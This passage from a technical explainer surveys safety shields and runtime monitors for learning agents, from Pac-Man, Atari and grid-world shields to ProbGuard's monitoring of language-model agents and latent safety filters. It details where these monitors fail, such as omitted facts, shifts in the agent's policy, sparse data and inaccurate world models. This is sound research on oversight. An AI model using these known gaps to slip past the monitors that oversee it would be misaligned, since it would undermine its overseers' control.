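The calculation for one state doesn't depend on what the shield does in others, so Jansen and colleagues analysed one decision at a time. They looked only ten steps ahead, because Pac-Man and the ghosts can reach only a small part of the maze in that time. This let them leave distant ghosts out of the model. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately, then combined the risks as if the ghosts were independent. The result was many models of about a million states each, small enough for a model checker. A model checker is a program that computes how likely a model is to reach a given set of states.

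The largest maze took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about six hours on one processor core. The runs don't depend on one another, so extra cores divide the time. The results for the 300 games of the training phase were:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
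| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but Pac-Man never won in the largest one. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, ten steps of lookahead are not enough to keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed. If there is a ghost at each end of a corridor, each poses little threat alone because Pac-Man can run the other way, but together they trap Pac-Man.

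A longer horizon would not necessarily have been better. The researchers had learned a model of the ghosts' behaviour by observing them in small mazes, and errors in such a model accumulate with every step it predicts.

Another way to reduce computation is to shield only the places where accidents are likely. In the same team's simulated warehouse, forklifts must avoid one another in narrow corridors, and the crowded area near the exit is the most critical. Without a shield, the learning forklift completed 16% of its runs. Shielding the two crossings closest to the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

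### Computing only around the current state

A shield built in advance covers many situations that never come up. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) does the analysis while the agent is running. Its example is a service robot that has nothing to decide until it reaches the end of a corridor. While the robot is driving, the shield works out where the robot and the other machines could be when it gets there. It then builds a small model of the next few steps from those positions, so the computer never has to hold the full state graph, and computes the risk of each route the robot could take. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that are too risky compared with the safest one.

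The researchers tried this on a two-player version of the game Snake. A state includes the shape of both snakes, and the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with their length. The snakes' length had little effect on computing time, but the horizon had a large effect. On one map, every computation with a horizon of up to 17 steps finished within a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and close to 30 steps the slowest took minutes. A wait of minutes may be fine for a factory robot whose tasks take that long anyway, but it's too slow for a game.

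With online shielding, the amount of computation grows with the horizon instead of the size of the whole environment. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues write that it suits large, changing or unknown environments. The shield can handle a new floor plan, but it must already have a model of how the other agents behave.

A safety filter that simulates only its own fallback policy needs even less computation, because it follows a single plan for the agent instead of all possible ones. But it rejects actions that would be safe with a better fallback.

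### Trying actions out in a simulator

Sometimes nobody can write down an environment's rules, but a program can simulate it. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) studies games for the Atari 2600, a console whose 128 bytes of memory alone have about $10^{308}$ possible settings. The games' rules are hidden inside an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so the researchers had no model to simplify, but the emulator can compute exactly what happens next.

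Before each move, the shield runs the emulator a few steps forward from the current state and labels each possible course of events as safe or unsafe. It then picks the action that the agent rates highest among those that lead only to safe outcomes.

The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and first tested five kinds of trained agent without a shield. All five violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent. In the game Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too rapidly. Every agent let this happen, although the player can always prevent it by briefly not firing. A shield with a three-step lookahead was enough to prevent violations of all the properties that the researchers had judged simple.

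Checking every possible sequence of actions becomes impractical in the Atari game Bowling. One of the properties says that the ball must never miss all the pins, but a miss comes hundreds of frames after the throw, so the search would have to look that far ahead to prevent it. The console has 18 possible actions, so there are 5,832 sequences of three actions, 1.9 million of five and 3.6 trillion of ten. *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives five steps as the method's typical limit and notes that it's usually too slow to use during training.

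A software agent can sometimes do something similar, such as running a delete command on a copy of the disk and checking what is left. But it can't copy a bank or the person who will read its email.

### Bounding the risk over an unlimited horizon

A short horizon leaves out failures that happen after it ends. To find the lowest achievable probability of *ever* entering the failure set $F$, we can remove the horizon from the equation for the probabilistic shield, so that the same unknown probabilities appear on both sides. If there are several solutions, the smallest is the right one. Linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints, finds this solution exactly but is slow in practice on large models. Value iteration is faster. It starts with 0 for every state outside $F$ and applies the equation repeatedly.

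Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. In the disk example, suppose the agent can only wait once it reaches state C, where just the backup is left. If the environment wipes the backup with probability 0.01 per step, the agent is certain to lose everything eventually, but value iteration's estimate of that probability after 100 rounds is 63%.

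*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a "sound" version called interval iteration. It adds a second calculation that starts at 100% and decreases, so the true value always lies between the two results. It stops when the gap between them is small enough, and the shield uses the upper value. In the example, the upper value stays at 100% from the start.

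Their shield also prevents the agent from taking the same small risk over and over, which an ordinary probabilistic shield allows. Each state carries a risk budget, the highest probability of failure allowed from that state on. When the agent acts, it chooses a budget for each possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. Suppose the agent is in state C with a budget of 0.02, and restoring the files is possible again. One wait leaves it with about 0.0101 and a second with about 0.0001. A third wait would carry a 0.01 risk of failure, which exceeds the remaining budget, so the shield forbids it and the agent has to restore the files.

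The largest environment Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested was a 15 × 19 Pac-Man maze with one ghost, which has just over 100,000 states when the coins are left out. The others had between 81 and 900 states. All of these are far smaller than the trillion states in the other Pac-Man study, but they solved each model in full and proved a bound on the total risk. The agents stayed within their risk bounds throughout training.

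The budget makes the state and action spaces larger, which can slow learning. In two tasks where the agent had to find a way past lava, the shielded agent took much longer to learn than an unshielded one, which headed straight for the goal. The method also requires someone to supply the transition probabilities for everything that matters to safety.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

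One can train a neural network to approximate the value function instead of storing a value for every state. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference, at sampled states, between its output and the value that the Bellman equation implies. There is no grid, so memory doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the equation then holds only approximately, and the error may be large in regions that training rarely sampled, so a value slightly above zero no longer proves that a state is safe.

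*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a related idea. The system learns a world model by playing and trains safety critics, networks that estimate the future penalty for safety violations. The shield simulates some steps in the world model and relies on the critics for later steps. This lets it look further ahead without longer simulations, which is useful because an earlier method based on a learned world model was limited to about 15 steps, according to Goodall and Belardinelli. The critics estimate the average penalty if the agent carries on as usual, so their output is not the worst-case margin $V$ of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

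Goodall and Belardinelli also prove how many simulated runs such a shield needs. If the model is exact, then to estimate the probability of staying safe within an error of $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to simulate

$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

runs. For an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, that means 1,060 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,060 runs are enough for a four-state disk and also for an environment with $10^{300}$ states.

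This avoids state-space explosion in a sense, but it has two limitations. First, with a learned model, the bound requires four times as many runs, and the model's predictions have to be accurate in every state. For a horizon of 15 steps and the same $\varepsilon$, the model's next-state probabilities may be off by at most about 0.003. It's hard to see how anyone could check this in an environment whose states they can't list. Second, small risks take many runs to measure. The formula requires 2.6 trillion runs to estimate a probability to within one in a million.

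### Hidden facts, other agents and unlimited actions

The analysis so far assumes that the current state is observable. Suppose instead that the agent cleaning the disk can't check whether the backup still exists. After one wait in state A, it could be in A or B. The shield then has to track the set of possible states and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. A model with $N$ states has $2^N - 1$ such sets, which is 15 for the disk but about $10^{301}$ for a model with 1,000 states. Since the number of states already grows exponentially with the number of facts, the number of sets grows doubly exponentially.

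Carr, Junges and colleagues built shields of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). They point out that when the agent can't observe the full state, finding the policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable in general, meaning no program can solve every case. This is difficult because the agent's belief is a probability distribution over states, and there are infinitely many such distributions. If the requirement is never to fail, it matters only which states are possible, not how probable they are. This makes the problem decidable, but it is still EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

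The tests used six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states, and computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds. Agents trained with one common learning algorithm violated safety in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes per task without a shield, and in none with one. Like the worst-case shield, these shields need no transition probabilities. An agent on the web almost never sees the full state, because it reads pages and not the databases behind them.

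Each additional agent multiplies the number of states. The Pac-Man model with one ghost had about 100,000 states, or roughly 300 configurations for Pac-Man times 300 for the ghost. A second ghost would make about 30 million, and four ghosts a few trillion. Computing safe actions is even harder if several agents have to stay safe together while each observes only its own surroundings. Könighofer and colleagues note that most verification problems are undecidable in such distributed settings, although researchers have built shields for particular cases.

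The number of possible actions is also a problem. A robot chooses from a continuous range of forces, and a language-model agent writes text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible commands of 20 tokens. One option for robots is to divide the range of forces into a finite number of cells, which again makes the grid larger.

To show that a state is safe, a shield for a text agent needs to find only one action that keeps the agent safe. It can therefore consider just a few well-understood commands, such as "restore the files" or "do nothing", and ignore the rest of the $10^{94}$ possible ones. This can make the computed safe set too small, which errs on the side of caution. The shield must also predict the outcomes of the one command the agent proposes. Unlike the agent's commands, the environment's possible replies must all be in the model for the guarantee to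 hold.

### Tools that build the shield automatically

For a long time, a shield also required a specialist to write the model and connect it to the agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) automates much of this. Its Python library, TempestPy, takes a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and computes the risk of every action in every state once before training starts. It then adds the result to the training environment as a pre-shield or a post-shield, which takes a few lines of code.

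A second library, MiniGridSafe, generates the model as well. It extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving characters. It then translates any such world into the input language of a model checker, which it can do because the library's code defines all the rules of the grid. For other environments, the user still has to write the model and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states.

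Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the tools on two of these grids. In the first, the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, and the shield blocks actions whose risk of ending in the lava exceeds 1% or, in a stricter version, 0.1%. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training, while the shielded agents had only a few accidents. In the second, the agent has to avoid an opponent. The shielded agent learned the task quickly, but the unshielded agent never learned to stay away from the opponent.

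According to the paper, the tools work only for small state spaces because they list every state explicitly. The planned additions are symbolic model checking, which describes whole sets of states by formulas, and automatic translation for a robotics simulator. So in 2026, building a shield has become easy for grid worlds. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, researchers had already tested most shielding methods in such environments by 2023.

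### What more computing power would buy

It's tempting to think that faster computers will take care of all this. The arithmetic above shows how much they would help. Here is what a computer a million times more powerful could add:

| Method | Gain from a millionfold increase in computing power |
|---|---|
| Backward computation over yes-or-no facts | 20 more facts |
| Grid with 100 points per dimension | 3 more dimensions |
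| Trying every sequence of 18 Atari actions | not quite 5 more steps |
| Estimating risk from random simulations | an error 1,000 times smaller |

These gains matter when a problem is almost small enough to solve. With three more dimensions, a grid that models a car's position and heading could also include its speed, its steering angle and the car in front. Extra cores also speed up any method that splits the problem into independent pieces. But leaving out Pac-Man's dots reduced the number of states by a factor of $10^{38}$, and no plausible computer could provide a speedup close to that. The largest reductions have come from finding structure in the problem. No amount of computing power yields a general solution to the undecidable problems.

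A shield can sometimes be useful even when an environment has too many states to enumerate. An Atari game has far more possible states than any computer could visit, but it is completely specified, because the emulator computes the next state exactly. A shield can therefore use the emulator to check whether actions are safe, at least a few steps ahead.

An online shop isn't specified in this way. We could in principle list every page of up to 900 tokens, since there are finitely many, but we don't have the transition function. Nobody has written down which pages can follow a click, how a seller might answer a question, or what the shop will do with an order after the agent has placed it. If a worst-case analysis assumes that anything can follow anything, then every action in every state, including waiting, might lead straight to failure. The first pass of the backward computation would mark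 all remaining states as dangerous, and the shield would have no safe action to offer. To avoid this, someone has to know enough about the shop to rule out some replies, and a faster computer doesn't provide that knowledge.

Suppose someone can describe the shop with twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has paid and whether it can still cancel, and can specify how each action can change them. That gives about a million states, which a laptop can process in seconds. Whether the shield protects anyone then depends on whether the twenty facts include the ones that matter for safety.

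## Choosing which facts about the world to track

Describing a shop with twenty yes-or-no facts is an example of predicate abstraction. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the state, such as "does a backup exist?" or "is the balance below $100?". The abstraction replaces each real state $s$ with its list of answers,

$$\alpha(s) = (p_1(s), \dots, p_k(s)),$$

so all real states with the same answers become one abstract state. In the disk example, a disk with ten thousand photos and a disk with one tax return are both in state A as long as each has a backup.

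The technique goes back to *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997), which used it to verify programs with infinitely many states. To build a shield this way, a designer has to choose the predicates and then determine how each action can change their truth values.

### When an abstraction is sound

An abstraction is sound if it allows every transition that the real system can make. If action $a$ can take the real system from $s$ to $s'$, then the model must include the matching step:

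$$s \xrightarrow{\,a\,} s' \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(s) \xrightarrow{\,a\,} \alpha(s').$$

Likewise, an abstract state counts as a failure if any real state it covers is a failure. A worst-case shield built on a sound abstraction protects the real system, because the real outcome is always among the outcomes the shield has checked.

Soundness can make a shield very restrictive. Suppose the environment can never affect the backup, so the four-state model lets the agent delete the files in A. If we drop the predicate about the backup, only two abstract states remain, "files exist" and "no files". Because "no files" covers both the harmless state C and the failure state D, a sound model has to treat it as a failure. The shield then blocks every deletion, so no data is lost but the agent never frees any space.

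An unsound abstraction may be more convenient. Suppose the designer keeps the same two states but takes the transitions from a month of logs in which every restore worked because a backup happened to exist each time. The model then lacks the transition for a failed restore. Restoring always leads from "no files" to "files exist", so the designer sees no reason to count "no files" as a failure, and the shield allows the agent to delete files that have no backup.

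Graf and Saidi use a theorem prover to ensure that the model is sound. For each step of a program and each predicate, the prover tries to show that the predicate must be true after the step, or that it must be false. If it can prove neither, the model allows both. A failed proof therefore makes the model less precise but never unsound. They tried this on a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel. The predicates from the program's conditions gave a model with five states, which was too coarse to prove that messages arrive correctly. Adding one predicate about the message currently in the channel made the proof possible.

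This method needs the program's source code, which an agent's designer doesn't have for other people's websites or for a kitchen. Probabilities are a further difficulty, because a list of possible outcomes can cover several real states by including all their outcomes, but a single probability can't be right for all of those states if their risks differ.

### Learning a model from recorded runs

In the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) pointed to recent progress in learning discrete world models. A well-developed example for language-model agents is *ProbGuard*, which Wang and Wei (2025) introduced in August 2025 and revised for a software engineering conference in October 2026.

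The running example is a household agent that is cooking dinner when someone asks it to fetch a package. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Tracking this rule takes three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The state is unsafe when the stove is on and the agent has been away that long.

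ProbGuard converts recorded runs into sequences of these abstract states and counts the transitions. The result is a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but, unlike a Markov decision process, no actions. In the stove example, the probability of going from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" to "stove on" is 31/184, or about 17%. If the runs contain $n_i$ transitions out of state $i$, of which $n_{ij}$ lead to state $j$, the estimate is

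$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of next states that the designer considers possible. The added 1 keeps the model from ruling out something just because it hasn't happened yet. After 97 transitions out of a state with three possible successors, a successor that never occurred still gets a probability of 1%. Transitions that the designer has declared impossible get zero, so a mistake there makes the model unsound.

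While the agent is running, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe state from its current one, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold $\theta$. In one example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its probability of staying safe is 0.86 and $\theta$ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the risky transition. It can halt the agent instead.

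ProbGuard estimates the risk if the agent behaves as it did in the recorded runs, whereas a probabilistic shield computes the lowest achievable risk. An agent that has just left the kitchen can go back, so its lowest achievable risk may be close to zero, but ProbGuard's estimate will be high if the recorded agent often forgot to.

### Results in households and on the road

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to learn each model. The results were:

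| Response to a warning | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at 0.9 removed nearly all unsafe behaviour, but it also ended most of the runs that would have succeeded. Cancelling tasks at random until completions fell to 10.42% would also reduce unsafe runs to about 7%. ProbGuard's 2.60% is lower, so its predictions are informative, but most of the improvement over the unmonitored agent comes from stopping almost everything. Re-prompting does much better against random cancellation. Random cancellation that left 47.74% of tasks completed would leave about 33% unsafe, compared with 14.07% for ProbGuard.

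ProbGuard was also tested in a driving simulator, with predicates such as whether a red light is ahead and whether the car has stopped. It warned before every violation in the seven test scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The paper's longest lead time, 38.66 seconds, came at the 0.7 threshold, so it is little evidence that the monitor can predict accidents, since it also flagged every safe drive.

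### How much thirty runs can show

Wang and Wei calculate how many runs it would take to certify their models with an error of at most 0.1 in the estimated probability, at 95% confidence. For the household tasks, a certificate covering every property expressible in a certain temporal logic would require between 530 and 100,000 runs. They used 30, and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data, not to certify it.

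Goodall and Belardinelli's formula for simulated runs gives an error of up to 0.25, at 95% confidence, when we estimate a single probability directly from 30 runs. That error is too large to tell the stove example's 0.86 from its threshold of 0.9.

The strong certificate can require so many runs because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can add up to a large error in the final risk. Suppose that at each step a car has a 0.0001 probability of stopping safely and a 0.0001 probability of crashing, and otherwise stays in the same abstract state. It will eventually stop or crash, so its risk of crashing is 50%. If each estimate is off by only 0.00005, at 0.00015 for stopping and 0.00005 for crashing, the model gives a risk of 25%.

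The conditioning number measures this amplification, and the required number of samples grows with its square. The conditioning number was at most 481 for the household models but between 10 million and 100 million for the driving models, where the car stayed in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. The strong certificate would need too many samples to be practical for the driving models, so Wang and Wei use a weaker one, which covers only the property that the monitor checks and requires 185 to 1,016 runs. The weaker certificate uses the plain frequencies, so an accident that never occurred in the data gets a probability of zero.

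*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) compared learning a model with statistical model checking, which runs the system many times and counts the violations. It found that learning a model might be less effective than counting, given the same time. But a monitor needs a risk estimate for each state the agent passes through, and a single count of violations over whole runs doesn't provide one.

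### The shared folder

A larger sample doesn't help if the model leaves out a fact that matters. Suppose an agent that frees disk space deleted 100 folders in its recorded runs, and 20 of the deletions broke another service that was reading the folder. The model doesn't track whether a folder is shared, so it assigns a risk of 0.20 to every deletion, and no threshold can separate the harmful deletions from the harmless ones. A shield that accepts risks up to 0.25 allows all 100, including the 20 harmful ones. If the designer lowers the limit to 0.15, the shield blocks all 100, including the 80 harmless ones.

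Adding the predicate "another service reads this folder" splits the same 100 records into 80 harmless deletions and 20 harmful ones. The estimated risks become 0 and 1, so a shield with either threshold blocks exactly the harmful deletions.

Next, suppose the owner replaces the agent with one that prefers large folders because they free more space. Of the folders it picks, 60% are shared. Without the extra predicate, the old model's estimate is still 0.20, so the shield goes on allowing every deletion, but the true risk is now 0.60. If $h$ stands for the hidden fact, the risk is

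$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{delete}) = \sum_h P(\text{harm} \mid \text{delete}, h)\, P(h \mid \text{delete}).$$

The factor $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{delete}, h)$ describes the environment, so it is the same for both agents, at 1 for shared folders and 0 for the rest. The factor $P(h \mid \text{delete})$ depends on which folders the agent tends to delete, and it rose from 0.2 with the old agent to 0.6 with the new one. Ten thousand more records of the old agent would have made the designer more confident in an estimate that was wrong for the new agent.

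The model omits a fact that decides the outcome, and its numbers are fitted to one agent's policy. Tracking the fact happens to fix both problems here, because the risks of 0 and 1 hold for any agent. Wang and Wei acknowledge the problem of omitted facts. Their method assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state, and they note that too coarse an abstraction can break this assumption and that their statistical guarantees don't cover the resulting errors.

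Even with a complete state, a Markov chain would still depend on one policy, because it mixes the agent's choices with the environment's reactions. The 31/184 in the stove example partly reflects how often the recorded agent chose to cook. An agent that cooks more often needs a new chain, even in the same kitchen. The warnings may also change the agent's behaviour, and ProbGuard doesn't update its model while it runs. A Markov decision process avoids the dependence on one policy by keeping a separate set of probabilities for each action.

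Even then, the records have to include the actions in question. A log of an agent that never empties the trash contains no information about what happens when it does. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) studies how much logged data it takes to estimate such probabilities when some policy chose the actions. The amount depends on how well the process mixes, which means roughly how quickly its starting state stops affecting its later states.

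### Intervals instead of single numbers

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of having too few samples by replacing each estimated probability with an interval that very likely contains the true one. The shield then assumes the worst-case probabilities within these intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, the shield provably keeps the total risk below its limit.

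If 20 out of 100 deletions were harmful, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 0.13 to 0.29. A shield with a limit of 0.25 would block the deletions, because the risk might be as high as 0.29. With 200 out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.23, and the shield allows them. The new agent's risk is 0.60, far outside both intervals, so the extra data from the old agent makes the shield allow harmful deletions that it would otherwise have blocked.

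Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator to sample every action in every abstract state equally often, between 10 and 20,000 times each, so that the samples don't favour one agent's habits. The designer still has to supply the right abstraction. If a fifth of the simulated folders are shared and the abstraction doesn't track which ones, the estimate is 0.20 again.

They compared their interval-based shields with shields that use single estimates, on a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man. The single-estimate shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when samples were few or moderate. The interval-based shields met it throughout, though they earned less reward until they had more data. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the requirement. The measurements are rough,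 since each safety rate comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds, but they agree with the proof.

No amount of sampling can show that a transition is impossible. After 100 deletions without any harm, the 95% interval for the risk still reaches 3.6%. The researchers therefore assume either that someone knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, the chance of missing a harmful outcome in 100 tries is at most 0.6%. The assumption is easy to check in a grid world but hard to justify for a backup service that might fail once in a hundred thousand days.

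### Finding the facts automatically

A designer can begin with a few predicates and let a program add more. Clarke and colleagues developed the standard approach, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The program starts with a coarse sound model and searches it for a path to failure. If the real system can't follow that path, it is a false alarm caused by the model merging states that behave differently. The program then adds a predicate that separates those states and searches again.

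*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) adapts this to systems that nobody can model by hand, such as a water treatment plant with 25 sensors and 26 software variables. Its program, LAR, learns a Markov chain from logs, starting with only the predicates in the safety rule. If the chain's risk exceeds the permitted limit, LAR uses statistical tests to check whether the paths to failure are real. If they don't seem real, it trains a classifier to find a new predicate that rules them out.

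This loop looks for missing facts only when the model is too pessimistic. In the shared-folder example, the model's estimate of 0.20 is below a limit of 0.25, so the model passes and the search ends. Wang and colleagues also assume that the logs contain enough variables to capture the relevant behaviour. A classifier can't find the predicate "another service reads this folder" if nobody recorded which services read which folders.

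Another option is to infer hidden facts from the agent's history. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses no predefined set of states. Its algorithm starts by treating every recorded history as a separate state, then merges histories that seem to lead to the same future behaviour. In one example, a water tank's valve may break if the controller moves it twice within three time steps. The history shows when the valve last moved, which can't be determined from the water level alone, so the algorithm can learn to distinguish situations where the water level is the same but the risk of breaking the valve is different.

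The shield is rebuilt regularly as the agent gains experience. It can block an action that the agent has never tried in a given situation if the algorithm has merged that situation with one where the action did harm. It allows other untried actions because the agent couldn't explore without them. In Waga and colleagues' experiments, the shield significantly reduced undesired events during training but didn't guarantee that there would be none. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a first accident does little harm, but it would not have prevented the loss of the developer's 700 gigabytes.

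Language models can also suggest predicates. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a vision-language model is given a recorded robot run and proposes concepts that might be useful for planning, and a learning algorithm selects among them. A model with general knowledge of computers might well suggest checking whether a folder is shared, even if the logs contain nothing about sharing. But *ExoPredicator* prompts the model for concepts that help a robot reach its goal, and the prompt uses successful runs, which may not show what can go wrong. It also assumes the robot already has access to all the object features needed to evaluate the predicates.

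### Missing records and thin data

Existing logs of language-model agents leave out many of the facts that a safety model would need. Kekatos and colleagues examined recorded runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge (a set of labelled agent records). None of the three contains real timestamps, structured descriptions of the state before and after a call, or information on whether an action is reversible. The stove rule couldn't be checked on such logs, because nobody could work out how long the agent had been away. An identifier for the object of an action, such as the file it deletes, is available in 34% to 47% of the records. Kekatos and colleagues propose a format with twelve fields per event. They point out that the software running the agent has all this information when it makes the call, so recording it would add little overhead.

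Even with better records, every added predicate divides the data further. Splitting 100 deletions by whether the folder is shared might give groups of 80 and 20. Five more predicates could split them into 64 groups, with fewer than two deletions each on average. Even for a group of three harmless deletions, the 95% interval for the probability of harm reaches 71%, so an interval-based shield would block nearly everything. A shield that used single estimates would treat deletions in that group as safe based on only three cases.

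Sampling in a simulator runs into the same problem. With five actions and 1,000 samples for each combination, ten predicates require about 5 million samples and twenty require about 5 billion. Wang and Wei's timing tests went up to 32 abstract states, which corresponds to five predicates. *AutoSpec* (2026), which learns safety rules for language-model agents, uses libraries of 16 to 24 predicates per domain. It can handle more because its rules only classify individual events, so it doesn't have to estimate how likely each combination of answers is to lead to another.

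A designer can avoid collecting some of this data by writing transitions by hand. The designer doesn't need to record 20 broken services to know that deleting a folder can break a program that reads it. If the designer puts that rule into the model, the new predicate requires no additional data about deletions. The agent then only needs a reliable way to find out whether a folder is shared. A command that lists the programs currently using the folder would help, but it would miss a service that reads the folder once a night.

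## Computing safety in a learned representation

Choosing facts by hand works only for facts that someone can name. Suppose a robot has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The outcome depends on how the bag folds, where the gripper holds it and how the sweets shift inside, and it's hard to see how anyone would write that down as yes-or-no questions or equations of motion. Latent Safety Filters (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead use a neural network to learn a description of the situation from camera images, then do the reachability analysis on that description.

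### From images to a value function

The method has three steps.

1. Train a world model on recorded observations and actions. An encoder compresses each observation into a vector of numbers $z$, the latent representation, and another network predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. The recordings have to include failures, so Nakamura and colleagues combined successful runs, random exploration and unsafe demonstrations.
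2. Label the recorded observations as safe or failed, and train a classifier to predict the label from $z$. Its output serves as the margin $g(z)$, which is negative for failures.
3. Learn the value function by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The learning agent can spill thousands of imaginary bags without spilling a real one.

The last step uses a modified version of the equation for $V$:

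$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,g(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z') \Big\}.$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the next vector that the world model predicts after action $a$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes the repeated updates converge. The learned $V$ then serves as the monitor and the policy that maximises it as the fallback, as in any Hamilton-Jacobi filter.

Nakamura and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was a navigation problem simple enough that they could compare the result with a filter computed from the true state. In the second, a simulated robot arm reached into clutter. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the objects but not topple them, so a minimum-distance rule would have been useless. In the third, a real arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The filter can guard against unsafe actions by either a policy trained by imitation or a person steering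 the arm remotely.

### Where the formal guarantee is lost

Because a network learns the dynamics from recordings, even a perfect solution of the equation would prove only that the robot is safe in the network's predictions, not in the real world. The classifier adds more errors, as does estimating $V$ from samples. The equation also has no opponent, so it uses the predicted next state, whereas the original equation used the worst possible one.

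Discounting can also assign a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the margin is 1 in every safe state and −1 at failure, and that the robot will fail in $n$ steps whatever it does. The equation then gives $V = 1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V$ is positive when $n$ is 69 or more, so a filter that allows every state with a positive value would treat a certain failure 69 steps away as safe.

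Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that such a filter can fail when its world model is inaccurate. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The plain latent filter let the car hit an obstacle because its value function still reflected the old speed. They also tested a filter from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, which checks for disagreement among several predictors. It too let the car hit an obstacle, because the predictors all made similar wrong predictions.

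A filter can also intervene too late when nobody has changed the environment. In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Ordinary errors in the world model delayed the plain filter until the vase had tilted too far to stop it from falling.

Cao and Bansal reduce such failures by measuring prediction errors as they happen. At each step, their filter compares the world model's predicted vector with the one the encoder infers from the new image. The recent differences set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value of $V$ inside that ball. They tested this by replaying recorded runs of a real robot arm using a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the best competing filter. However, the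 filter can allow for an error only after it appears, and Cao and Bansal say that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

### Facts that the encoder drops

A learned representation can leave out a fact that safety depends on, just as the hand-chosen predicates left out whether a folder was shared. This can happen because training rewards the encoder for making the next vector predictable, and such a fact may not help much with prediction.

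Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal while a block, visible to the camera, sits somewhere in the way. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that used the ordinary world model's representation made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, because the encoder had left the block out of that representation.

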